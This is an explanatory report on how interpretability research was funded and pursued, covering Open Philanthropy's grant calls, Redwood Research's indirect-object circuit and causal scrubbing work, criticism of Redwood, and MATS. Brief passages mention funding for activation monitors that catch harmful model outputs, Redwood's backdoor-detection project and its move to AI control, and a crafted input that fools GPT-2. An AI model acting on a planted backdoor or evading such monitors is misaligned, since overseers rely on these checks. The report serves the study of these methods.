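Chris Olah, by then at Anthropic, wrote the interpretability part of the call. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, who ran the call, credit him in *Interpretability* (2021) and explain that they posted the text themselves so that he would not feel obliged to answer comments. Open Philanthropy had known Olah for years and had once contributed $25,000 to a prize he helped endow for clear explanations of machine learning. Longterm Wiki's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning — General Support* lists Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean and DeepMind as the other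 backers.

Olah argued that testing and human feedback may take care of problems that developers can anticipate. Software engineers read code to catch the problems they can't anticipate, and Olah asked for research that would let people do the same with neural networks.

Proposed methods had to work on standard, widely used networks and be able to find algorithms nobody expected, so they could not assume in advance what a network computes. They also needed a plausible path to explaining a whole network without the labour growing exponentially with model size. But Olah preferred a rigorous account of one small part to a loose account of everything, and he recommended that newcomers study single features and circuits as a fairly safe way to get an interesting result.

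Olah proposed a distant goal of completely understanding one modern network. One way to show this would be to write all the weights by hand, from the theory alone, and get a network that works the same way. The closest anyone had come was with InceptionV1, an image classifier whose neurons were about 30 percent explained. The largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered had about 50,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model. Olah also asked whether one could "unfold" a network whose neurons each carry several meanings into a larger one with one meaning per neuron. His team took up that question in its work on superposition and then with sparse autoencoders.

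Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had led a team at OpenAI and was on Redwood's board, agreed with nearly all of this. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, he said he would put even more emphasis on understanding tiny parts in detail, and he credited Olah for much of his growing optimism about the field.

Olah, who described what Open Philanthropy should look for in other researchers' interpretability proposals, was a founder of Anthropic, a company in which Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested. This was neither secret nor improper. Olah had named the young field and had more experience of this kind of work than almost anyone, so he was a natural person to ask. But his description centred the call on one approach, as he expected most successful proposals to resemble the Circuits work, though he was open to other ideas.

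The winners' backgrounds varied more than one might expect from this. Belinkov is an authority on probing, in which a small classifier is trained to detect a property from a model's activations. Ganguli came from physics and theoretical neuroscience. Applicants evidently did not need to belong to Olah's circle or copy his methods closely.

### Other ways to get a grant

Open Philanthropy had said that it might invite outstanding grantees from its open call to apply for larger and longer grants, and Bau is the clearest case. After his share of the April 2022 awards, his lab received three more grants, totaling $1.77 million, by May 2024. Open Philanthropy also funded Sincxpress, which makes online courses, through a separate open call for courses on subjects relevant to the funder's work (Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development*). The Sincxpress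 course is on Udemy for a modest fee, and the grant also pays for free videos.

Open Philanthropy funded Leap Labs, a company that worked on interpretability methods that apply to any kind of model. It says it made the grant mainly on the recommendation of an unnamed external technical adviser.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit known for its open-source language models, received the largest grant for interpretability research alone. Its leaders got the grant after talking to Open Philanthropy about their recent and current work, and they found the process very easy. The money pays for Nora Belrose's research and the people she hires, whereas Redwood received general support. Open Philanthropy funded a more specific project at Harvard, where Wattenberg and Viégas are studying whether language models form internal models of the user and of themselves as distinct agents.

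Longterm Wiki lists Beckstead as the investigator for Redwood's first four grants. An investigator is the staff member who examines a proposal and makes the case for it. There was no public competition. The published description covers Redwood's work in one sentence and gives no reason for the amount.

### The 2025 call

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy issued a much larger call. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas, including eight favourites and three where applicants faced a high bar.

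Eight of the 21 concern interpretability or a closely related topic. In the table, white-box methods use a model's internals, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs.

| Research area | Mark | What Open Philanthropy wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Star | Useful results on realistic tasks, compared with the best black-box methods |
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Star | Estimates of how likely an output is when it is too rare to find by sampling |
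| Activation monitoring | None | Probes that catch a model's harmful or false outputs as it runs |
| Finding feature representations | None | Alternatives that address the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders |
| Toy models | None | Small networks that help to explain puzzling behaviour in large ones |
| Externalizing reasoning | None | Models that do more of their reasoning in readable text |
| Interpretability benchmarks | None | Standard tasks for comparing methods |
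| More transparent architectures | Dagger | New kinds of language model that are much easier to interpret |

The emphasis had moved from understanding to practical use since Olah's text. In 2021, a careful account of one circuit was a good application even if it had no practical use yet. In 2025, the starred area on white-box techniques required a comparison with the strongest methods, both those that use a model's internals and those that ignore them, because Open Philanthropy said researchers had found few cases where interpretability did better than the latter. Its detailed guide gives the example of researchers who tried to reduce a model's bias by adjusting its sparse-autoencoder features, which worked no better than careful prompting.

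Basic research remained eligible, though the funder preferred other work. In the guide, the funder invited applicants to reverse-engineer more small networks completely, since researchers might otherwise draw too many lessons from the few they had already worked out. It also invited tests of the common assumption that models represent concepts as directions in activation space.

The dagger on new architectures is more surprising. Olah had listed models designed to be easier to interpret among his further ideas in 2021, and in March 2023 FAR AI received $100,000 to develop one. Two years later, Open Philanthropy advised applicants who could work on other subjects to avoid the area, though it still accepted proposals if they aimed to build something at least comparable to Pythia, a family of small open language models.

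Open Philanthropy said that the list favored areas its evaluators knew and was not an objective ranking. Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect an answer in two weeks. Open Philanthropy expected most grants to be between $50,000 and $5 million, and planned to decide about two months after receiving the full proposal.

The call limited overheads, the share a university takes for its general costs, to 10 percent of a project's direct costs. Universities often charge far more, so Open Philanthropy offered to give the money as a donation to institutions that waive overheads on donations. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* records the $743,500 for Potts at Stanford as a gift, so that money may have been given this way.

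### The smaller funders, and FTX's unpaid promise

The Long-Term Future Fund's grants range from roughly $5,000 to $200,000, and even a small grant can decide whether someone works in the field at all. *Arthur Conmy*, published by the ARM Fund, an offshoot run by some of the same grantmakers, describes a typical example. In July 2023 Conmy received $52,000 to spend six months on mechanistic interpretability with Neel Nanda. The grantmakers cited Conmy's earlier contributions to good research and Nanda's record of supervising junior researchers well.

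The fund was not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 45 percent of its money in 2022. In 2023, Open Philanthropy agreed to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million, while the fund found other support. The fund was then spending about $1 million a month across all its subjects and had slightly less than that in reserve. Its managers still chose the grants themselves, separately from Open Philanthropy.

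The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Redwood about $1.27 million. Longterm Wiki lists a $1.3 million grant from January 2022, which is probably the same one, and another $1.1 million for general support a year later. The fund asks several advisers to value each application separately, then uses an algorithm to combine their valuations into a proposed set of grants, which makes it harder for one enthusiastic adviser to decide a grant alone.

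The FTX Future Fund promised Redwood $6.6 million, a third of what Open Philanthropy gave, but Redwood never received any of it. The promise was perhaps not a fully independent endorsement, because Beckstead, who was by then running the Future Fund, had investigated Redwood's first grants while at Open Philanthropy.

FTX's collapse also affected people who had never applied to it for funding. At the end of 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards because less money was available for this kind of work overall. Its managers estimated that 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new standards.

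Manifund, a charitable funding platform, gives selected people a budget to distribute as they see fit. One of them is Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Manifund's page *Neel Nanda* lists several small payments for interpretability research in 2026, including one of $15,000 and one of $5,400. He has been a grantee, a grantmaker, and the mentor whose reputation helped Conmy get a grant. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it puts beginners whom a few well-placed people don't know at some disadvantage, whatever the merits of their proposals.

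### Redwood's ties to its main funder

In March 2023 a group of anonymous critics argued that Redwood was too close to Open Philanthropy. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives was on Redwood's four-person board. Another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with another grantmaker there. Many Open Philanthropy staff worked at Constellation, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space.

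The critics thought these conflicts of interest might partly explain why such a young organization received so much money. Redwood had little record beyond its founders' reputations when it was first funded. By the critics' count, it had about 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a much older group at the University of California, Berkeley, but had not produced 3.5 times as much. They conceded that Redwood compares better by headcount, since the two groups had similar numbers of people working on alignment.

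They also argued that Redwood had less reason than most research groups to write up its work. Most groups publish partly because funders need something to judge, but Redwood's main funder could learn about its unpublished work through the board and the shared office. Outsiders therefore had little basis for deciding whether the grants were good.

Redwood saw a draft and sent corrections. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, replied publicly that the critics' way of judging research would make any ambitious program look bad in its early years. He rated Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, on a par with research scientists at a top university, and some of the critics said this had changed their view of Shlegeris. Steinhardt did not discuss the conflicts of interest, and noted that leaving a point out did not mean he agreed or disagreed with it.

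The critics were right about the risk but did not show that the ties changed any decision. Close contact gives a funder better information as well as a reason to be lenient, so a grantmaker who knew Redwood's founders well might have backed them for sound reasons. The usual remedy is for people with such ties to stay out of the decision and for the funder to publish its reasoning. The funder did not say in its public description of the 2021 grants whether anyone stood aside, or explain why a new laboratory should get $9.42 million when applicants to that year's open call could ask for $1 million at most.

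## What did Redwood Research contribute to interpretability, and why did it stop?

Redwood's first project, begun in 2021, tried to train a language model that would never continue a story by having someone get hurt, but fell well short. Redwood then turned to interpretability and published its two best-known results in late 2022. One was a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The other was causal scrubbing, a general test of whether an explanation of a network is right. Explanations of small networks, including Redwood's own, did so poorly on the test that the organization's leaders gave up interpretability a few months later.

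### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. They chose the task partly because a simple rule solves it: find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, was a co-author. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, his role was to tell Wang to look for the biggest circuit anyone had found.

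A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit for Mary minus the logit for John. This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, so Mary was typically about 35 times as likely as John. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of the sentences.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers developed a technique called path patching. They first ran the model on the original sentence, then on a version with the same grammar but three unrelated names and so no right answer, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". Next they chose one head and one destination, either a later head or the output. They ran the original sentence again, but replaced the chosen head's signal to the destination with the one it had produced for the altered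 sentence, while keeping the other heads on the way at their original outputs. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head had been sending the destination something that the task required.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found three late attention heads that had a large positive effect on it. These heads attend mostly to Mary and copy whatever name they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers. To check the copying, they simulated what each head would do if it attended perfectly to a given name. The name was among the five most likely outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

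To find out why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John, the researchers then patched the signals that determine where the name movers attend. They found four more heads, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John). When they altered these heads' output, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads pass on both which name is repeated and where it first occurred, and the position has the greater effect.

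But the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so some earlier head must have brought the position of the first "John" there. Another round of patching led to two groups of heads, and one more led to the heads that supply one of those groups. The whole circuit has seven classes of heads.

| Class of head | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
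| Induction | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal that John is a repeat |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend directly to the first one and send the same signal |
| S-inhibition (4 heads) | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from John |
| Name mover (3 heads) | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover (2 heads) | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
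| Backup name mover (8 heads) | Copy the name when the ordinary name movers are switched off |

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads predict the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which here would be "went". In this circuit, their output unexpectedly serves as a pointer to a position, and Wang and colleagues did not establish how.

More surprisingly, when the researchers switched off all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over the copying. They guessed that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Because of such backups, researchers can't always tell how important a component is by removing it.

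### How good was the explanation?

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Here M is the whole model, C is the circuit and F is the average logit difference. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names.

A circuit is faithful if it performs like the whole model, so F(M) − F(C) should be close to zero. The gap was 0.46, which means the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's logit difference.

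A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses. Removing the same set of heads K from a complete circuit and from the model should affect both equally, so the difference between F(C without K) and F(M without K) should stay small. It did when the researchers chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst K, adding one head at a time, the difference reached 3.09. That is nearly as large as the model's whole advantage for the right name, so the circuit fails the hardest version of this test.

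The minimality test checks whether each head is needed. For every head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low, as some changed the logit difference by only about 1 percent of its original value.

They also tried a smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it did much worse on the easier completeness tests. A circuit can therefore reproduce a model's behaviour very well and still leave out parts that the model uses.

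The explanation also covers only attention. GPT-2 small has other layers, called MLPs, between its attention layers, and Wang and colleagues left these intact. The model could still do the task when they disabled any single MLP other than the first, but not when they disabled all the later ones together.

The circuit did suggest a way to fool the model. It depends on detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues repeated both names by adding a short sentence about Mary (she "had a good day") just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked John above Mary 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent before. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

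Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token and results can be compared with published findings. The circuit is now so well known that GPT-5 can list its main parts, although it credited the work to Anthropic in an answer reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). The circuit is therefore a poor test of whether an AI agent can do this kind of research, since the agent may remember the answer.

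### Causal scrubbing, step by step

The three criteria were designed for circuits of attention heads. Redwood wanted one procedure that would work for almost any explanation, without a researcher having to judge each case. Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and six colleagues presented the procedure in Redwood's *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022.

Every explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to some parts of the network. If the explanation is right, the network should do as well as before when the activations in those parts are swapped for activations from other inputs that differ only in those ways. The procedure makes as many of these swaps at once as the explanation allows.

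1. The researcher draws the network's computation as a graph, draws a simpler graph of what it is supposed to be computing, and says which node in the first corresponds to each node in the second.
2. The program picks a reference input at random and works backwards from the output.
3. Where a node depends on a part that the explanation includes, the program picks another input at random from those that give this part the same value under the explanation. It computes the part's activation from that input, repeating the procedure for everything further back.
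4. Where a node also receives signals from parts that the explanation leaves out, the program takes those signals from a completely random input.
5. The program runs the node on this mixture of activations. When it reaches the output it records the loss, the usual measure of prediction error, and it averages the result over many reference inputs.

Redwood's example is an imaginary network that receives three numbers and must output whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. Under the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. For the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is greater than 3 in both, so A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other. B's activations are not interchangeable, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's activation can come from any input.

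Other researchers usually set an activation to zero or to its average, but either can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Replacing the activation with one from another real input keeps it in its usual range and removes only its connection to the current input.

In the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, Redwood turns the result into a percentage by comparing it with the loss when the correct labels are shuffled among the inputs:

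share of loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

In this example, suppose that each of the first two numbers independently has a 50 percent chance of being greater than 3, and that the network always gives the right answer a probability of 90 percent. Its loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. If the hypothesis is right, scrubbing doesn't change the loss, and the score is 100 percent.

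If the researcher overlooks B and thinks that only the first number matters, B's activation will come from a random input, which makes the network give the wrong answer in a quarter of cases. The loss on each mistake is −ln 0.1, or 2.303, so the average loss rises to 0.655. With shuffled labels, the answer and the label disagree in 37.5 percent of cases and the average loss is 0.929. The explanation therefore scores (0.929 − 0.655) / (0.929 − 0.105), or 33 percent, even though it misses one of the network's two checks.

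### Two explanations that fell short

Redwood first tried the method on a small transformer that it had trained to tell whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Its researchers already thought they knew how the model worked. In their account, two attention heads checked that the string started with an opening parenthesis and had as many opening as closing ones, and a third checked that no parenthesis closed before it had opened.

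The explanation recovered 88 percent of the loss when it specified in detail how the first two heads got their information, 84 percent when it did so for the third head, and 72 percent when it did so for all three. More detailed explanations tend to score lower because they allow more swaps, and this one combined activations from up to 51 inputs. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was subtly wrong in several ways.

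Even the 72 percent score may overstate how good the explanation was. At that score, the scrubbed network's loss was 1.22. About 26 percent of the strings were balanced, and a program that ignored its input and always gave that probability would have had a loss of only 0.573. The formula compares the scrubbed network's loss with the loss on shuffled labels. Because the network is extremely confident, the loss on shuffled labels was very high (about 4.4, working back from the other figures), which raised the score. Redwood's researchers thought the explanation still had some value, since a few mistakes greatly increase a very confident network's loss.

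The second test was on induction heads in a language model with two attention layers. In the standard account, one head marks each token with its predecessor and a later head searches for the mark. This account recovered 35 percent of the loss. Redwood raised the figure to 86 percent by revising the account to let the induction heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information from the first layer reach them, and treat three first-layer heads that attend to repeated tokens as a special case. Redwood acknowledged in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* that its final hypothesis was neither fully specific nor fully understandable to people.

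Induction heads exist and do roughly what Olsson and colleagues described, but the simple explanation leaves out most of what the heads contribute, at least in the model Redwood studied and on the text it chose. Redwood also used causal scrubbing to test the explanation of the indirect-object circuit, and Shlegeris later described the results as mediocre.

### What a score can rule out

A low score is evidence that something the explanation treats as irrelevant does matter. A high score is weaker evidence, and Redwood Research listed several ways in which a wrong explanation can pass:

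- Two properties always occur together in the data. If every sentence that mentions Paris also mentions France, scrubbing can't show which of the two a component detects.
- The explanation leaves out a part that works against the right answer, as the negative name movers do. Scrubbing can then make the rest of the circuit look more effective than it is.
- Separate swaps remove a correlation between two activations that was hurting the network, so the scrubbed version does better than it should.

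Researchers who tested the method on cases with known answers found a more general version of this problem. The score is an average, so improvements on some inputs can cancel out worse results on others. If scrubbing lowers the loss from 1.0 to 0.5 on half the inputs and raises it to 1.5 on the rest, the average doesn't change, and the explanation gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about every input.

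The procedure can also be too strict. It allows a swap only when the explanation assigns exactly the same value to both inputs, which rarely happens if a component represents something continuous, such as a proportion. One early reader liked the idea but worried that its standard for a genuine circuit was too high.

The scores were also hard to interpret, and a few months after publication a member of the team admitted they had been wrong to think they knew how. Scores near 95 percent would have suggested that an explanation was basically right, but the actual scores were much lower, and it was unclear whether such explanations were mostly right or nearly useless.

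Academic researchers had been working on a related theory called causal abstraction, and readers of Redwood's post immediately pointed out the similarity. Geiger (2025) includes causal scrubbing and path patching, along with many other methods, in a single mathematical framework, but few people use Redwood's method in practice.

### REMIX: interpretability by a crowd

Causal scrubbing was supposed to let many inexperienced people do interpretability research at once. Previously, reviewers had to study each explanation closely before trusting it, which limited how many people a senior researcher could supervise. With an automatic test, they could at least reject bad explanations quickly.

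In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood ran the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), a month-long program in Berkeley. It hoped participants would explain many more model behaviours, as its staff had explained the indirect-object task. It also wanted to find people to hire and to practise running large joint projects, in case alignment research ever needed them.

Applicants needed basic Python and some linear algebra but no interpretability experience, and Redwood welcomed people from biology, physics and economics. Applicants took programming tests and were interviewed, and those accepted received a stipend. Participants spent the first week learning Redwood's software and methods, programming in pairs as in MLAB, Redwood's earlier machine-learning bootcamp. They then investigated behaviours in small models, mostly under the direction of Redwood staff, presented their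 findings and criticized one another's.

Between 30 and 50 junior people took part, though the laboratory never had more than about 15 researchers of its own. People familiar with the program told the anonymous critics of 2023 that many projects failed in ways that more mentoring could have prevented. The ratio of participants to researchers makes this easy to believe. A beginner can learn from an automatic test that an explanation is wrong, but the test can't suggest a better one or identify which behaviour is worth studying.

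Little published research seems to have come out of REMIX. It may have worked better as training, though Redwood soon had no interpretability team for its graduates to join.

Shlegeris had already expressed doubts in the announcement. He called the approach "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. Redwood had picked tasks like the indirect-object one because they looked easy to explain, and he suspected that models mostly rely on huge numbers of small correlations. He still thought the program was worth running, partly for the training and experience people would get from it.

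### The critics and Steinhardt

The anonymous critics who questioned Redwood's ties to Open Philanthropy in March 2023 also thought its research was underwhelming for the money. They made four main complaints about how Redwood worked.

Redwood had few senior researchers. Its most experienced machine-learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics considered equivalent to a new PhD. Shlegeris had spent three years as a software engineer and two at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did a very different kind of research. Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano were experienced but advised only part-time.

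Redwood appears to have hired almost exclusively from the effective altruism community. If so, it meets the recruitment test for an EA link, as well as the funding and governance tests, which it meets through Open Philanthropy.

Redwood left much of its work unpublished and often posted the rest on the Alignment Forum, which few machine-learning researchers outside the AI safety community read. Only two of its papers had been accepted at conferences, one on the injury project and one on the indirect-object circuit. Some of the critics' reviewers had seen unpublished work and thought it was generally worse than what Redwood had released.

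Finally, Redwood kept changing direction. It had largely dropped the injury project, was already moving away from interpretability, and had dismissed several people at each change. About ten people had left by then. The critics also described dismissals with little warning and frequent burnout. They blamed the burnout partly on management, but said it might also reflect whom Redwood recruited, since many recruits expected powerful AI soon and thought a catastrophe likely. Redwood privately disagreed with their claim that its leaders did not see work culture as a priority.

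The critics admired the indirect-object paper but thought it no better than two others from the same period, one mainly by two independent researchers and the other by two PhD students. This comparison supports their complaint about cost, since neither of those papers needed a $20 million laboratory. But it weakens their case for senior staff, since neither pair was more senior than Redwood's team, though the students presumably had supervisors.

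Steinhardt, a co-author of the indirect-object paper, thought the critics relied too much on hindsight. They had called the injury project's failure "wholly unsurprising" because hundreds of researchers had failed at similar problems over almost a decade. He replied that one could tell an equally convincing story about any ambitious project that failed. He said people had advised him against many of his most successful projects and would have said the same about those if they had failed.

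Steinhardt did agree that Redwood had taken too long. He thought it had spent weeks on a difficulty that people who knew the literature would have recognized, and that it should have realized after a month or two that its approach was not working. The critics accepted that Redwood had chosen a reasonable problem, but still thought that more reading beforehand would have helped. The two sides ended up fairly close on the injury project. Steinhardt's defence hardly covered Redwood's interpretability work, which Redwood's own leaders later judged more harshly than the critics had.

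Redwood's approach to publishing also had some support. A researcher who mentored newcomers through MATS argued that reviewers' tastes are a poor guide to good interpretability research, and that writing for them can distort a project. This is a reason to avoid conferences, but it doesn't justify leaving findings unwritten, as Redwood did with a study that could have been useful to others.

### Why Redwood left

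In his unpublished study, Greenblatt wanted to know how language models with two to four layers decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He picked this question because the choice between the two words accounts for a relatively large part of such a model's total loss. That made it a fairer sample of what the model does than a question chosen because it looked easy.

Greenblatt broke the computation into the effect of each word alone, then the effects of words in combination, and read a lot of web text to see what each term responded to. He found many small rules. One gave more weight to a word if it had a capital letter, and another partly cancelled that effect. He saw no simple way to write down the full computation, or to reproduce the model's predictions without training another model. Shlegeris recalls learning that what models do is "cursed and complicated".

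This and the scrubbing scores changed their view of the field. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say they had believed that researchers understood several behaviours of small models well, and were shaken to find that the explanations did so badly. Greenblatt thinks the literature had overstated how deep the understanding was, though he says they may have read it carelessly. He thinks researchers often find one real mechanism and mistake it for the whole explanation because they do not measure how much of the effect it accounts for.

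While REMIX was running, Redwood decided to stop working on interpretability. During a week's break in December 2022, Shlegeris spent time alone in the classroom, asking himself whether mechanistic interpretability made sense, and became steadily more sceptical. He and Greenblatt also went through the possible uses of interpretability and nearly always found an easier way to get the same result.

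In early 2023 Redwood looked for problems where access to a model's internals would give a clear advantage. One project tried to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and simple methods did better than the sophisticated ones inspired by causal scrubbing. Later that year Redwood moved to AI control, a new research program. Open Philanthropy had given it general support, so Redwood could change its research topic without giving up a grant.

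Shlegeris has since said he wishes Redwood had never worked on interpretability. In a review posted below Redwood's original article, he called causal scrubbing solid work whose main value was convincing Redwood to stop. He now thinks nobody will produce faithful explanations of realistic models. He would judge methods that use a model's internals by whether they help with practical tasks, which Open Philanthropy also asked for in parts of its 2025 call. He and Greenblatt made a similar case to Neel Nanda in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, urging him to favour projects with an immediate use.

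Their conclusion goes further than their evidence. Redwood tested a handful of explanations in small models, all from before sparse autoencoders came into wide use. Greenblatt notes that his results may not fully carry over to larger models, although he suspects that size mostly doesn't help. Still, the scores do seem to show that several well-regarded explanations were much less complete than people had assumed.

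Shlegeris says Redwood's negative results had little influence on others, partly because causal scrubbing is tedious to implement and makes researchers' own explanations look bad. Anthropic, with money from some of the same donors, expanded its interpretability research while Redwood was abandoning its own. Greenblatt worries that Anthropic's leaders expect too much of interpretability.

### Where the authors went

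A total of twelve people wrote the indirect-object and causal scrubbing papers, and Shlegeris was an author of both. Two of the causal scrubbing authors had left Redwood by March 2023, and most of the others left later.

| Author | Paper | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin (Rowan) Wang | Indirect object | Alignment research with Anthropic |
| Alexandre Variengien | Indirect object | Conjecture, then the French Center for AI Safety |
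| Arthur Conmy | Indirect object | Google DeepMind |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Indirect object | Berkeley, and co-founder of Transluce |
| Buck Shlegeris | Both | Redwood |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Causal scrubbing | Redwood |
| Lawrence Chan | Causal scrubbing | METR |
| Adrià Garriga-Alonso | Causal scrubbing | FAR AI |
| Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill | Causal scrubbing | Apollo Research |
| Jenny Nitishinskaya | Causal scrubbing | OpenAI |
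| Ansh Radhakrishnan | Causal scrubbing | Anthropic |
| Nate Thomas | Causal scrubbing | Constellation |

Thomas was Redwood's chief executive. His forum profile, *Redwood Research and Constellation*, includes notices inviting researchers to apply for Constellation's fellowships. Chan went to METR, which measures what AI systems can do and does not specialize in interpretability.

At least four of the twelve kept working on interpretability. Conmy, Garriga-Alonso and Goldowsky-Dill co-wrote the 2025 review of open problems with Sharkey and others, and Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining what happens inside models.

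Conmy and Garriga-Alonso also helped develop ACDC, a program that searches for circuits automatically. It goes through a model's connections one by one and removes those that make little difference to a chosen behaviour. One of its authors says causal scrubbing inspired it, so Redwood's method had some influence on the field after Redwood left it.

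## How did MATS bring newcomers into interpretability research?

Redwood's month-long program in the winter of 2022–23 had many beginners and few people to guide them. MATS, which had started a year earlier, first chooses which researchers to support as mentors, and each mentor then selects newcomers to supervise, usually a handful. Some of those newcomers have produced widely cited interpretability research, although MATS originally planned to focus on a different subject.

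### From a Stanford trial to a nonprofit

In autumn 2021, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a six-week trial of the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS). Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was the only mentor. SERI asked mentors on a Cambridge course in AI safety to suggest promising people, interviewed them, and paid those it chose for ten hours of work a week. They worked through Hubinger's reading list, and then each explained and extended an existing piece of research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum. Hubinger used the results to decide who could go on to two months of original research.

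SERI used "alignment theory" to mean reasoning about alignment from first principles rather than running experiments, and interpretability was not the aim. But interpretability became part of the program as soon as MATS took on more mentors. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists a paper in which Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda reverse-engineered small networks that had learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. Jessica Rumbelow, another scholar that summer, later ran Leap Labs, the interpretability company that Open Philanthropy funded, and returned to MATS as a mentor. SERI listed Nanda as a mentor for the following winter.

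The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that handles administration for research groups, managed the money for MATS at first. It received $195,000 from Open Philanthropy for the first program, and the funder's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records another $1,008,127 for the second. AI Safety Support later paid the scholars' stipends. MATS became an independent nonprofit in 2024.

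The table shows how many people took part. The figures come from MATS's cohort pages, including *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*, and from two staff reviews, one of summer 2023 (Rocket, Gil and colleagues) and one of the following winter (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues).

| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 |
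| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 |
| Summer 2026 (announced) | 120 | 100 |

The summary of the winter 2023–24 review puts the number of mentors at 20, but the review itself lists 23. MATS ran a summer and a winter cohort each year until 2026, when it added an autumn cohort. It had trained more than 500 people by the time it advertised the autumn cohort.

Applications to MATS have grown much faster than places. The program received 461 applications for summer 2023 and 429 for the next winter, and accepted about 15 percent each time. For summer 2026 it had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers, or 5 percent, according to an unsigned analysis of the selection data that appears to come from MATS.

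With so many applicants, mentors can no longer read every application. In 2026 a language model screened out the weakest and graded the rest. On the empirical track, where most interpretability research belongs, the score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS first multiplied the research score by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how close the applicant's experience was to the streams they wanted. Someone from a distant field therefore lost 40 percent of their research score, which could lower their total by up to a fifth of the maximum. About 600 people passed this stage and could apply to mentors. The formula does not exclude newcomers, but a physicist who has never worked on language models now has to be considerably better than someone already in the field to get that far.

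### One applicant's way through Nanda's stream

Nanda documents his selection process more fully than most mentors. Someone who applied to him in August 2025 first had to do some research. Nanda asked applicants to choose an interpretability problem, spend about 12 hours on it and 20 at most, and send him a write-up with a short summary. He was looking for a hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and clear writing, and said he cared more about promise than credentials. He encouraged applicants to use language models, and even supplied a file of papers, code and tutorials from the ARENA course to paste into one. (MATS's general application for summer 2026 forbade such help.)

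Nanda planned to invite the best 32 or so to five paid weeks online, starting at the end of September. They would spend the first three weeks part-time, reading, attending talks and trying small projects, and the last two full-time, working in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda would then choose about eight people, largely on how well they did in the sprint.

He had used much the same system in the winter of 2023–24, when 30 people started and 10 got through. Those trainees watched him do research live and heard him lecture on sparse autoencoders. They also discussed four papers in reading groups, three by Anthropic's interpretability team and one by Redwood on the indirect-object circuit. Beginners among them therefore learned the subject largely from the work of two organizations that EA donors had funded.

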